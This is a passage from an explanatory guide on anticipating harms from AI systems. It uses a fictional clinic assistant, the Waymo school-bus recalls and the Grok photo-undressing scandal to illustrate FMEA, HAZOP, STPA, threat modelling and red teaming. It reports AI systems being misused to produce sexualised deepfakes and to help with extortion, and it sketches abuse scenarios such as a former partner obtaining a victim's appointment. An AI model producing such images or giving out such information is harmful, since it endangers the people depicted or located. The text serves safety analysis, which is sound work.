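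The task can be much shorter. In the survey for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), some participants read about a use of generative AI and said what could go wrong, how likely it was and what the consequences might be. Others read a version in which the failure had already happened and judged only its likelihood and consequences. The clinics could ask patients similar questions in a waiting room. The second version would suit a team that knows how its system fails but not how the failure would affect people.

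*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares posts on Reddit, a discussion site, with expert lists of harms to find out whether users identify harms that experts have missed. Some posts described grief after a company discontinued an AI companion, a harm that appeared in none of the expert lists reviewed. The lists covered harms to society as a whole, such as environmental damage, better than the posts did. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and it is hard for an individual to trace a society-wide problem to a particular product.

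These people were describing what they had experienced, so the comparison doesn't show that they would have foreseen it. But a scenario could have revealed it quite quickly. For example, it could start with a widower who talks to an AI companion every evening, then change one condition by having the company close the service.

### Doubts about stories

A vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, people judge an outcome more probable after hearing that it occurred, and in a pre-mortem they are deliberately told that it did. A manager who remembers the man with the clot may neglect duller errors that happen every day. The manager can avoid this by using the story only to identify the event and estimating its likelihood from other evidence, such as how many Sundays went by without a nurse last year.

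Writing a second ending also helps. The review cites Hirt and Markman's finding that considering any alternative outcome had benefits similar to considering the opposite one, though evidence that this improves doctors' reasoning is limited. In the clinics' second ending, the man's daughter visits on Sunday afternoon, sees his leg and drives him to hospital. This makes his death seem less inevitable, and the team also learns from it that patients who live alone are in more danger.

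Another problem is that writers, including experts, reuse familiar plots. Touzet and colleagues note that published scenarios for advanced AI tend to concentrate on a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological threats. Language models may not help much if their prompts settle the plot in advance. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, the prompt names the type of harm, such as unemployment, so the resulting story may add interesting circumstances but is unlikely to reveal a new kind of harm. It is better to start with an ordinary document, such as a nurses' rota or a calendar of public holidays, and change something in it before deciding what the story is about.

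Finally, no one can imagine every possible scenario. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond complains that when companies say they can't anticipate everything, they mean that they won't try. Hammond is right that an incomplete search is better than none, but even an incomplete search can produce too many scenarios to review easily. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 risk scenarios about AI agents for 2,078 work tasks. At five minutes each, a person would need about 17 working weeks to read them.

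Many scenarios lead to the same event. Flu, a snowstorm and a resignation can all leave the clinics' queue unread, so one statement can cover all three, with the causes listed underneath. Changing one condition at a time also keeps the work manageable. If the team picks eight conditions, such as staffing, language and time of day, and gives each three values, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If it instead starts from an ordinary day and makes one change per story, it needs only 8 × 2 = 16 stories, which is about a day's work at half an hour each. Changing two conditions at once adds 28 × 4 = 112 more. The team could write only the pairs that look most likely to interact, such as staffing and language. On some holidays, for example, a nurse will be reading the queue, but the only one who knows Spanish will be away.

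## How do a system's limitations become harms in different places of use?

When a team uses scenarios, it starts with a person in a setting and looks for what might go wrong. It can also start with a known weakness of the system and look for the settings in which that weakness would hurt someone.

Finding the limitations is often the easy part. The company behind the clinics' language model has probably published a system card, which describes what the model can do and where it performs poorly. The clinics can also test the assistant themselves and group its mistakes by what they have in common, which is called error analysis. Suppose they try it on 500 old patient messages and it misreads ten, or 2%. Eight of those ten mix English and Spanish, although only 50 of the 500 messages do. The assistant therefore misread 16% of the mixed messages and 0.4% of the rest.

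The clinics can see from these figures when the assistant makes mistakes, but not when those mistakes cause harm. Misreading a dose could hurt someone, while misreading a joke about the car park would not. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns a limitation into a harmful event, and the clinics need to find as many of these conditions as they can.

### Harm without a fault

The term comes from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles. An earlier standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, but ISO (2022) explains that it assumes a car is safe as long as it works as intended. A car that relies on cameras and complex software can be dangerous even when nothing is broken, for example if it fails to recognise what is in front of it. ISO considers this problem especially relevant to machine learning.

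ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency and distinguishes two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving system that can't handle an uncommon motorway sign because its specification left the sign out. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera that can't see through fog.

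The clinics have both kinds of insufficiency. The assistant has trouble with mixed messages, which is a performance insufficiency that a better model might fix. It also repeats a sentence promising patients a nurse on days when no nurse is working. This is an insufficiency of specification, and a better model would repeat the sentence too.

In the ISO standard, a triggering condition leads to dangerous behaviour by the car, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on the rest of the situation. For a clinic, it is simpler to look for all the circumstances that together lead to harm, of which there may be several. ISO describes a car that steers itself on the motorway while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. For an accident to happen, something has to make the car steer wrongly, the driver has to be inattentive at that moment, and something else has to stop the camera from noticing.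 Engineers who tested the steering and the camera separately could be satisfied with both and miss this combination.

ISO 21448 also divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the clinics, the four areas might contain the following:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A patient asks about opening hours in a mix of English and Spanish | A patient describes a dose in a mix of English and Spanish |
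| **Unknown** | A patient writes entirely in capitals, which nobody has tested but which works well | A patient dictates a message, and her phone writes "fifteen" where she said "fifty" |

Writing down the examples in the bottom row makes them known, which is the purpose of the exercise. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the whole method relies on shrinking the unknown and hazardous area until no unreasonable risk remains. Analysis moves some situations into the known area, where engineers can change the design or restrict how people use the system. Long test drives and monitoring after release reveal others that nobody thought of. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) lists the steps in order: define the system's operating conditions, identify triggering conditions, write scenarios around them, and turn the scenarios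 into concrete tests.

Defining the operating conditions is harder for a chatbot than for a car. A taxi company can restrict its cars to certain streets and weather. The clinics can announce that the assistant works in English and Spanish, but a patient who speaks Portuguese may still write to it in Portuguese. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues for requiring an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces a vehicle out of the conditions it was designed for. The clinics could adopt the same rule and send messages in Portuguese to a person instead of letting the assistant guess at an answer.

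### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for school buses and then drove past them while children could still be getting on or off. Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to wait until the bus has turned off its flashing red lights and pulled in its stop arm.

When Waymo recalled the software, it told the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that two features had combined to cause the problem (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). The older feature kept Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Then, on 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

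No part of the system had broken. In the terms of ISO 21448, which the recall report doesn't use, this looks like an insufficiency of specification, because the software prioritized moving out of the way over staying stopped. The triggering condition was a stopped school bus that the car appeared to be blocking.

A stopped school bus is a familiar situation. Waymo's older software contained the same feature and, by the company's account, did not behave this way. The update therefore moved the situation from the known and apparently safe area to the unknown and hazardous one. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that, for AI in general, even risks developers understand can appear quite differently depending on the state of the system. A list of triggering conditions is valid only for the version of the system that the team examined.

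Waymo broadly deployed the new software in mid-September, and the first known incident took place on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

NHTSA began investigating on 17 October, after a media report about one car in Atlanta that drove around the front of a bus, close to children getting off. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the regulator reasons that earlier incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. At that rate, a once-in-a-million-miles situation comes up about twice a week, so a developer with a large fleet can't dismiss a triggering condition just because it sounds rare.

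The fix did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus.

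Almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. This was the right part of the system to ask about, because changing how the software ranks its priorities can't stop a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer, and either error leads to a car driving past children. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them.

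A team that listed only what the software might do wrong could easily have missed the remote assistant. Engineers have more orderly methods for searching a system, and three of them suit the clinics: FMEA, HAZOP and STPA.

### FMEA: how could each part fail?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to military technology of the 1940s. A team lists the parts of a system, asks how each could fail, and traces each failure to its effect on a person. Many teams also score the failures, but that can wait until the analysis stage.

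Language models make the first step awkward. Wisakanto and colleagues contrast them with power grids, which engineers can divide into generators, transformers and breakers whose failure rates they know or can model. A neural network doesn't come apart so neatly. The clinics can get around this by treating each job that the assistant does between receiving a message and sending a reply as a part. A few rows of their FMEA might look like this:

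| Part | Failure mode | Immediate effect | Effect on the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the medicine | Confuses two similar names | The advice is about the wrong medicine | She takes something she is allergic to |
| Reading the dose | Misreads the unit when a message mixes two languages | The assistant approves a dose that is too high | A child gets three times the prescribed amount |
| Booking | Offers a day when the clinic is closed | The patient finds the door locked | His stitches stay in too long and the wound becomes infected |
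| Sending the reply | Cuts off the end of a long answer | A warning is missing | He drives after taking a sedative |

The test results become useful in the second row. The clinics already know that the assistant misreads one in six mixed messages, so they look for a word that would be dangerous to misread. In Spanish, a *cucharadita* is a teaspoon, or 5 ml, and a *cucharada* is a tablespoon, or 15 ml.

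> A doctor tells a father to give his two-year-old daughter 5 ml of liquid acetaminophen. The father writes to an AI assistant in English, says that he has been giving her "una cucharada", and asks if that is right. The phrase means a tablespoon, but the assistant reads it as a teaspoon and says yes. He continues to give her three times the prescribed dose, four times a day, and it damages her liver.

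The triggering conditions are now fairly clear: the patient must be small, the medicine must be a liquid, and the parent must measure it with a kitchen spoon and write about it in two languages. Someone at the clinics can test the assistant's reply in a minute, and a nurse will know how many parents use kitchen spoons.

FMEA is good at this sort of detail because it makes people ask about things as small as a unit. It is much weaker when nothing fails, so it would probably miss the unsafe advice to the patient on warfarin, where every part worked as designed. It also tends to consider one failure at a time. An FMEA of Waymo's software might well have included "fails to detect a school bus", but the cars in the recall had detected the bus and were stopping or had stopped for it.

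### HAZOP: how could each function go astray?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from what each function should do. The team applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more" and "late", to that intention, and asks what each deviation would mean and whom it could hurt. For the function "pass urgent messages to the nurse", the clinics might write:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible harm |
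|---|---|---|
| No | The message never reaches the nurse | A man with chest pain gets advice about heartburn |
| More | The assistant passes on far too many messages | The nurse skims them and overlooks a newborn with a fever |
| Part of | The nurse gets only half of the message | She reads about a rash but not about the swollen tongue |
| Late | The assistant asks six questions before it alerts her | A man with very low blood sugar is too confused to answer the phone when she rings |
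| Other than | The message arrives under the wrong name | A daughter writes about her mother from her own account, and the nurse checks the daughter's allergies |

"More" is probably the most valuable word here because it prompts the team to consider excessive caution. People usually worry that an assistant that sorts messages will miss an urgent one, and the obvious response is to make it more cautious. If it then passes on 200 messages a day, at two minutes each, the nurse needs almost seven hours to read them. An FMEA could also list excessive caution as a failure, but nothing in its procedure would prompt the team to do so.

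The guidewords originally described physical quantities in chemical plants. "More flow" has an obvious meaning, but "more advice" could be a longer answer, a more confident one, or an answer to a question the patient didn't ask. The team should consider each of these meanings, because they lead to different harms. That makes the study longer, and 20 functions with seven guidewords already produce 140 prompts, or nearly 12 hours of discussion at five minutes each.

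HAZOP's main weakness is that it doesn't question what a system is intended to do. The clinics never intended the assistant to notice that an elderly man who writes every week is becoming confused, so no deviation from its intended functions would describe that loss. The Waymo case is less clear. Someone who applied "more" to "keep out of the way of buses" might have asked what would happen if a car did this too much, though this is easy to suggest in hindsight.

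### STPA: who controls what?

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding harms that arise from how people and machines direct one another, whether or not any part has failed. It builds on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's proposal in the early 2000s that safety depends on how all the parts of a system interact. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes its four steps.

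The team first agrees on the losses it wants to prevent, the hazards that could cause them and the boundary of the system. It then draws a control diagram. A controller is a person, organisation or program that directs something else through control actions and receives feedback from it. Each controller acts on its own picture of the situation, which may be wrong or out of date.

In the clinics' diagram, the assistant tells patients what to do and changes the calendar, which the receptionists also change. The clinics' staff direct the assistant through its instructions, and the outside company directs it by updating the model.

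In the third step, the team takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, lists four possibilities. Here they are for one of the assistant's control actions, telling a patient not to eat before an abdominal scan:

- **The controller doesn't take the action.** The patient has breakfast, and the clinic postpones a scan that would have found a tumour.
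- **The controller takes it when it causes a hazard.** The assistant tells a patient with diabetes to fast but says nothing about her insulin.
- **It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.** The instruction arrives after breakfast.
- **It lasts too long or ends too soon.** The patient keeps fasting after the reason for it has gone.

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could happen. For the fourth action, the team sees from the diagram that the assistant sets when the patient stops eating and a receptionist can change the time of the scan, with no feedback between the two.

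> On Monday evening the assistant tells a man with diabetes to eat nothing after midnight, because he has a scan at eight. In the morning a receptionist moves the scan to four in the afternoon. The man takes his usual insulin and keeps fasting. After more than fifteen hours without food, he faints at the wheel on his way to the clinic.

The assistant gave a normal instruction for a morning scan, and the receptionist was only rearranging a busy day. FMEA would have had trouble finding this event, and HAZOP might have found it only if someone had treated fasting and scheduling as a single function.

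STPA is less helpful with fine detail. It would lead the team to write "the assistant approves an unsafe dose", but not to examine the word *cucharada*. It also depends heavily on the diagram. Rismani and colleagues warn that analysts can leave out the social parts of a system, and that control and feedback arrows don't represent shared decisions or mutual influence well. If the clinics' diagram showed the elderly man's weekly phone call as feedback to his doctor, its disappearance would stand out, but someone would have to know about the calls to include them.

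Engineers have also used STPA to look for triggering conditions directly. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes a vehicle analysis that produced 103 scenarios, of which 55 had causes that could relate to triggering conditions under ISO 21448. Most of the others involved faults in control units or communication networks, which the older standard covers. A carmaker with separate teams for the two standards would have to sort all of these scenarios, but the clinics would want both kinds.

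### What happened when people tried this on AI

For a long time, few AI developers used these methods. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) reports on interviews with eight people who worked on complex engineered systems or taught the subject. Formal hazard analysis was mainly used in regulated industries, such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, people thought it took too much time, and some organisations avoided looking for hazards in case they became liable for what they found. One interviewee had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for its schedule. Another pointed out that the work never ends, because a system has changed by the time a team has reviewed it.

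The sample is very small, at eight of the 37 people the researchers approached. Some of the others may have kept quiet for the same legal reasons.

Rismani and colleagues then tested whether STPA works for AI by applying it to three real systems: a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian program that learns to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin, and the image generators that some artists use to plan videos. To prepare for the sepsis analysis, Rismani held one meeting with the program's developers and relied mostly on a published paper. Preparing for the insulin analysis took monthly meetings over eight months, and preparing for the image generator analysis took eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The team produced nine control diagrams and an adapted version of STPA called PHASE.

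The basic steps worked, but the researchers had to extend the losses beyond injury and damage to include privacy, comfort and, for the artists, creativity. They also found a type of cause that STPA doesn't normally consider, because it usually deals with systems whose abilities stay fixed. Retraining, updates or new uses could change what an AI system did faster than its safeguards changed. Waymo's August update, a year after the study first appeared, fits this description well.

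For the sepsis program, a diagram can reveal a hazard that an accuracy check would miss. The program could pass the check, and a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alarm or trusted it too much. Rismani and colleagues argue that people can see this hazard only by looking at the data, the program and the doctor together.

The study has clear limits as evidence. One researcher did most of the analysis, the team identified the benefits by reflecting on its own work, and nobody applied a different method to the same systems. The study shows that STPA can produce a sensible list for quite different kinds of AI, but only an experiment comparing methods could show whether that list is longer or better than another method's.

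More recent work has turned to the most advanced models. Mylius notes that the leading developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but do not describe any systematic method for identifying hazards. He argues for STPA on the grounds that these companies surround a model with filters, monitors, identity checks and emergency procedures, and that harm can come from how these safeguards interact. Touzet and colleagues also adapt FMEA and STPA for advanced AI. They stress that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, a problem that better diagrams won't solve. An analyst can show in a diagram that a model's output reaches the patient but can't be sure what that output will be.

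The time STPA takes remains the most practical objection to it. Mylius responds with a pilot at Google, in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, using STPA to look for reliability problems in a service. They found defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is encouraging, although the judgement was made with hindsight and the incidents concerned service reliability. The clinics don't have two engineers to spare for five months, but they could follow Mylius's suggestion to start with the worst loss, such as a patient's death, and then decide whether to continue based on what they find.

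### The same system somewhere else

All three methods produce a list of potential harms for a particular place. Suppose the chain opens a clinic in a town where half of all messages mix English and Spanish, instead of one in ten. If the error rates stay the same, the assistant will misread 0.5 × 16% + 0.5 × 0.4%, or about 8% of messages. The overall error rate is about four times as high, even though the model and its system card haven't changed.

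Some triggering conditions exist only in certain places. People from Spain or Argentina usually write two and a half milligrams as "2,5 mg", while Mexicans write "2.5 mg". An assistant that ignores the comma reads 25 mg, so even "works in Spanish" describes an environment too broadly. Some families of Mexican origin treat a child's stomach trouble with *greta*, a traditional remedy that can consist mostly of lead. If a mother asks whether she can give it with an antibiotic, and the assistant mistakes greta for a herbal tea, the child may be poisoned. A team elsewhere that has never heard of greta could go through every guideword without thinking of this.

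A red-teaming exercise in Singapore applied the same idea on a larger scale. In late 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the non-profit Humane Intelligence recruited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to try to get four language models to produce culturally biased answers, in English and in the languages of the region. Just over 50 of them, specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology, met in Singapore, and the others took part online. The authority published its report in February 2025.

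The models stayed the same while the languages and cultures changed, so the design resembles a scenario in which the team changes one condition at a time. The testers got biased answers in the regional languages as well as in English, so a developer who had tested only in English would have had an incomplete list of harms. A developer can't use the exercise to estimate how often ordinary users would see such answers, because the testers were looking for them.

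The institution matters as much as the language. Rismani and colleagues point out that the sepsis program's place in the control diagram depends on the hospital, so two hospitals with identical software but different rules would need different diagrams. Doctors control how the alarm is used if they may ignore it. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the alarm in effect controls them, and a false alarm leads directly to unnecessary tests on a premature baby.

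Waymo's cars have also had problems on particular types of road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026) covers cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) covers cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The second problem may have occurred because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is similar to what had happened with the school buses. An engineer who remembered the buses could have asked where else one safety rule might override another, and freeways would have been a good place to check.

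For each new town, the clinics can reuse their list of limitations instead of repeating the whole search, because the limitations come mostly from the model. They go through the list with someone who knows the town. For each limitation, that person describes what is different there, such as how patients write, which remedies they use, or how far away the nearest hospital is. After a model update, the clinics have to rerun the 500 messages, even in the same town, to check whether the assistant still makes the same mistakes.

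## How are misuse and abuse anticipated?

As far as anyone knows, the patients who sent the 500 messages that the clinics rerun wanted ordinary help. Other people may want to use the assistant against a patient, as the former partner used the housing chatbot against the tenant, and a search for failures can miss the harm they do. In 2023, users of the online forum 4chan used ElevenLabs's speech generator to make hateful and violent recordings in the voices of celebrities. These recordings did damage because the voices were convincing, whereas an FMEA of the generator might have listed an unconvincing voice as a failure.

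Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, cites this case as an example of malicious misuse, in which the user intends harm and the developer does not. In harm by design, such as an app made to produce fake nude pictures of real people, both usually intend harm. The difference matters because a safeguard has to target the right person.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling comes from computer security, where engineers use it to work out who might attack a system and how. To anticipate misuse of an AI system, a team can ask five questions:

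1. Who might misuse the system?
2. What do they want?
3. What access do they have?
4. What does the system add to what they could already do?
5. Who gets hurt?

Suppose a woman registered her husband with the clinics five years ago so that he could write on her behalf while she recovered from surgery. She has since left him because he was violent and moved to another part of the city, but nobody removed him from her file. He wants to find her. He still has a valid account of his own, so unlike the man in the housing case, he doesn't have to trick anyone.

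The fourth question takes more thought. He could always have rung reception, but a receptionist might remember the separation or wonder why he was asking. The assistant answers at two in the morning, and because the exchange isn't urgent, no staff member reads it.

> A man is still registered as a relative who may write on behalf of his former wife, who left him because he was violent. He asks the clinics' assistant when her next appointment is. The assistant tells him the day, time and clinic. He waits for her in the car park and attacks her.

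A stricter identity check would not help, since the assistant knows exactly who he is. The clinics would have to ask whether relatives need to see appointment times at all, and how long their permission should last. The same questions bring up quite different people:

| Who | What they want | Access | What the assistant adds | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A son who controls his elderly mother's care | No doctor to see her bruises | Registered relative | It cancels visits without asking why | The mother |
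| A patient tired of waiting | An earlier appointment | His own account | Nobody hears his voice when he exaggerates | Sicker patients in the nurse's queue |
| A criminal gang | A ransom | None, so it has to break in | A new route into the calendar | Thousands of patients |

Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, and that frameworks for anticipating misuse are still immature. They consider misuse of the most advanced models especially hard to anticipate because what these models can do depends on how people prompt them and which tools they connect. The company that developed the clinics' language model doesn't know that the clinics let relatives write in, so it could not have thought of the former husband, and only the clinics can answer the question about access.

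### Malice, carelessness and good intentions

Most people who misuse the assistant will mean no harm. One patient carelessly forwards its advice about a painkiller to a friend with the same backache, without considering that the friend has kidney disease. Another patient asks the assistant to translate a surgical consent form for his grandmother. The assistant works in both languages, but nobody has tested it on legal documents, and she signs without learning that she might not have a normal voice after the operation.

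The team searches for each kind of misuse differently. To find malicious use, it looks for a motive. To find careless use, it looks for times when people are tired or in a hurry. Well-meant misuse is easiest to find by asking what else people need that the assistant appears to offer, especially at hours when nobody else is available.

Misuse and abuse also need different remedies. A sentence saying that the assistant can't translate consent forms would probably stop the grandson, but a warning would not stop the former husband. Malicious users also adapt, so a safeguard that works in the first month may not work in the sixth.

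Intent is not always easy to classify. Hoffmann calls it a spectrum, with many incidents in the middle that result from negligence or even reckless disregard of harm that was easy to foresee. The company, as well as the user, can be negligent or reckless.

### Where the ideas come from

A team can begin with a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It would help the clinics anticipate the criminal gang. It would help much less with the former husband, because he only asks the assistant a question and doesn't attack it.

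Red teaming can cover both misuse and abuse. The organiser picks one person from the threat model and gives a tester only that person's aim and access. For example, the tester playing the former husband would get an account registered as a relative's and would probably succeed with the first message. Each success is then recorded as a full statement of a harmful event, along with the version tested.

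Testers' findings depend heavily on their brief. The volunteers in the Singapore exercise were looking for cultural bias, and that is what they found. If the clinics told their testers to make the assistant give dangerous medical advice, nobody would ask it about appointments. A brief that names only the person and the aim makes testers more likely to find problems nobody expected.

A red team's failure to find problems is weak evidence that a system is safe, because real users far outnumber the testers. Ten testers who each made one picture a minute for a 40-hour week would make 24,000. In early January 2026, the chatbot Grok posted that many about every 70 minutes. Language models can run far more tests than people can, but like human testers, they need a brief on what to look for.

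After release, developers can study real use, but this raises a privacy problem, particularly in a clinic. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a method that avoids having staff read conversations. A language model summarises each conversation without personal details, a program groups similar summaries, and analysts look at groups large enough not to reveal any one person. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing text to raise websites' search rankings. No single conversation had broken its rules, so a reviewer reading them one by one might have approved them all.

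This protection will also hide the former husband, because the method shows only large groups and he is one man. The clinics could instead count the accounts that repeatedly ask about another person's appointments and nothing else, which wouldn't require staff to read messages.

Developers also publish what their investigators find. Hoffmann cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI that state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China had used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, some in healthcare, and extort money from them. Such reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse occurs, but weak evidence of how common it is, because they cover only what investigators looked for and managed to detect.

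### Grok and the altered photographs

Grok is made by xAI, a sister company of the social network X. In the spring of 2025, xAI enabled Grok's public account on X to edit pictures. A user could reply to somebody's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered version publicly in the same thread. On 23 and 24 December, xAI also added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people.

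In the following days, users asked Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that interest surged on 31 December, when Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many.

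Conger and colleagues conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse, estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children, using a definition that included swimwear. It extrapolated its figure of more than 23,000 images of children from 101 in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, restates this as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which is a firmer claim than the sample supports.

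On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and a week later it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing.

*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, provides the best evidence of what the companies had considered beforehand. An xAI assessment mentioned that people could use Grok to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given the existing safeguards. One safeguard limited requests from people who had not logged in, so that "bad actors" would need an account that xAI could ban. The regulator found that xAI had not considered large numbers of users generating such deepfakes.

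xAI also did not assess the public account separately. It told the regulator this was unnecessary because the account involved no new data processing and was only another way to access existing services. A new means of access is a reason to redo a threat model, even if xAI's answer may be a natural one to a question about data processing. Here, it meant that a humiliating picture went straight to the victim's friends, colleagues and followers.

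The companies dispute the regulator's conclusions. They say that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate, that "adversarial users" deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that they are taking all reasonable steps to prevent such images. British and EU regulators are also investigating. In October 2026, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open, with no findings.

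### What was foreseeable, and from what?

It is easy to call a scandal foreseeable afterwards. A fairer test uses only evidence that existed before the "Edit Image" button did.

This kind of misuse was foreseeable because xAI had already described it in writing. Apps that produce fake nude pictures were also widely available, and Hoffmann found dozens of incidents involving them in a public database. The public form of the abuse was also foreseeable, because it had already happened on the same account. Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to 'Remove Clothes' from women's photos on X*, reported in May that Grok was answering requests to undress women in public threads with pictures of them in bikinis or lingerie. Users needed no elaborate trick to get these pictures. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* notes that Grok began refusing the requests after the report, so xAI had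 apparently learned of the problem.

In August, 15 consumer, privacy and child-safety groups asked US authorities to investigate another Grok feature, a "spicy" mode for making videos. Users could not apply it to real photographs they had uploaded. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025) warned that lifting this restriction "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Large numbers of such deepfakes did follow, but users made them with Grok's picture editing rather than its video mode.

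The scale was much harder to predict. One of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people had 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023, according to researchers cited by Conger and colleagues. A forecast based on that figure would have been far too low, and nobody could have predicted when Musk would post. But xAI could have seen that "low" was wrong without predicting millions of images. The tool was free, required no skill, was attached to other people's photographs and posted its results in public, so it was likely to attract more than a few determined offenders.

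The 2014 ISO/IEC guide defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The definition leaves open how much a supplier should know about behaviour, but it should at least cover what people have already done repeatedly. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a case about scam advertisements, the European Commission complains, among other things, that Meta did not sufficiently assess tactics that scammers use repeatedly. Meta can still contest this.

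Beyond past cases, the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable misuse is blurred. For example, few people would think unprompted of a burglar using the clinics' assistant to find out when a family will be away from home, but the idea seems obvious once someone has suggested it. Where the law requires companies to consider foreseeable misuse, the distinction can determine who is to blame. It matters much less to a team making a list, because an extra entry takes a few minutes. The burglar belongs on the list if the team can describe a motive that people are known to have and a way for him to get access. The team can leave him out if the scenario also requires a skill or a coincidence that nobody can make plausible.

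### Could the list help abusers?

A list of ways to misuse a system might help someone misuse it. This is a serious concern when an entry describes a technique that attackers don't yet know, such as a way to exploit an unpatched flaw in the clinics' software. In that case, the clinics should tell only the people who can fix the flaw.

Most entries are not like that. The statement about the former husband contains nothing a violent man couldn't work out for himself, but a receptionist who reads it may start checking who is on a patient's file. In the Grok case, people learned what was possible from the pictures in their feeds, and keeping the risk assessment secret would not have changed that. It makes sense to share the person, aim and harm widely, and to keep any working method in a restricted record.

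### Hackers and husbands

Another worry is that dramatic attackers will take up all the attention, and there is some evidence for this. xAI planned for "bad actors" but overlooked the mass of ordinary users. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence while users were becoming dangerously attached to ChatGPT. Incident databases can reinforce this focus. Hoffmann warns that the one she used contains too many attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalism.

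The dramatic attackers still belong on the list, though. Suppose the clinics have 40,000 patients, and one in a thousand has a violent former partner still on file. That puts 40 people in danger now, while the gang may never come but could expose all 40,000 at once. To keep the less dramatic attackers from being overlooked, the team can set aside a session on attackers who have no technical skill but already know the victim. A worker from a women's refuge would probably contribute much more to that session than security specialists.

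## Who should take part, inside and outside the organisation?

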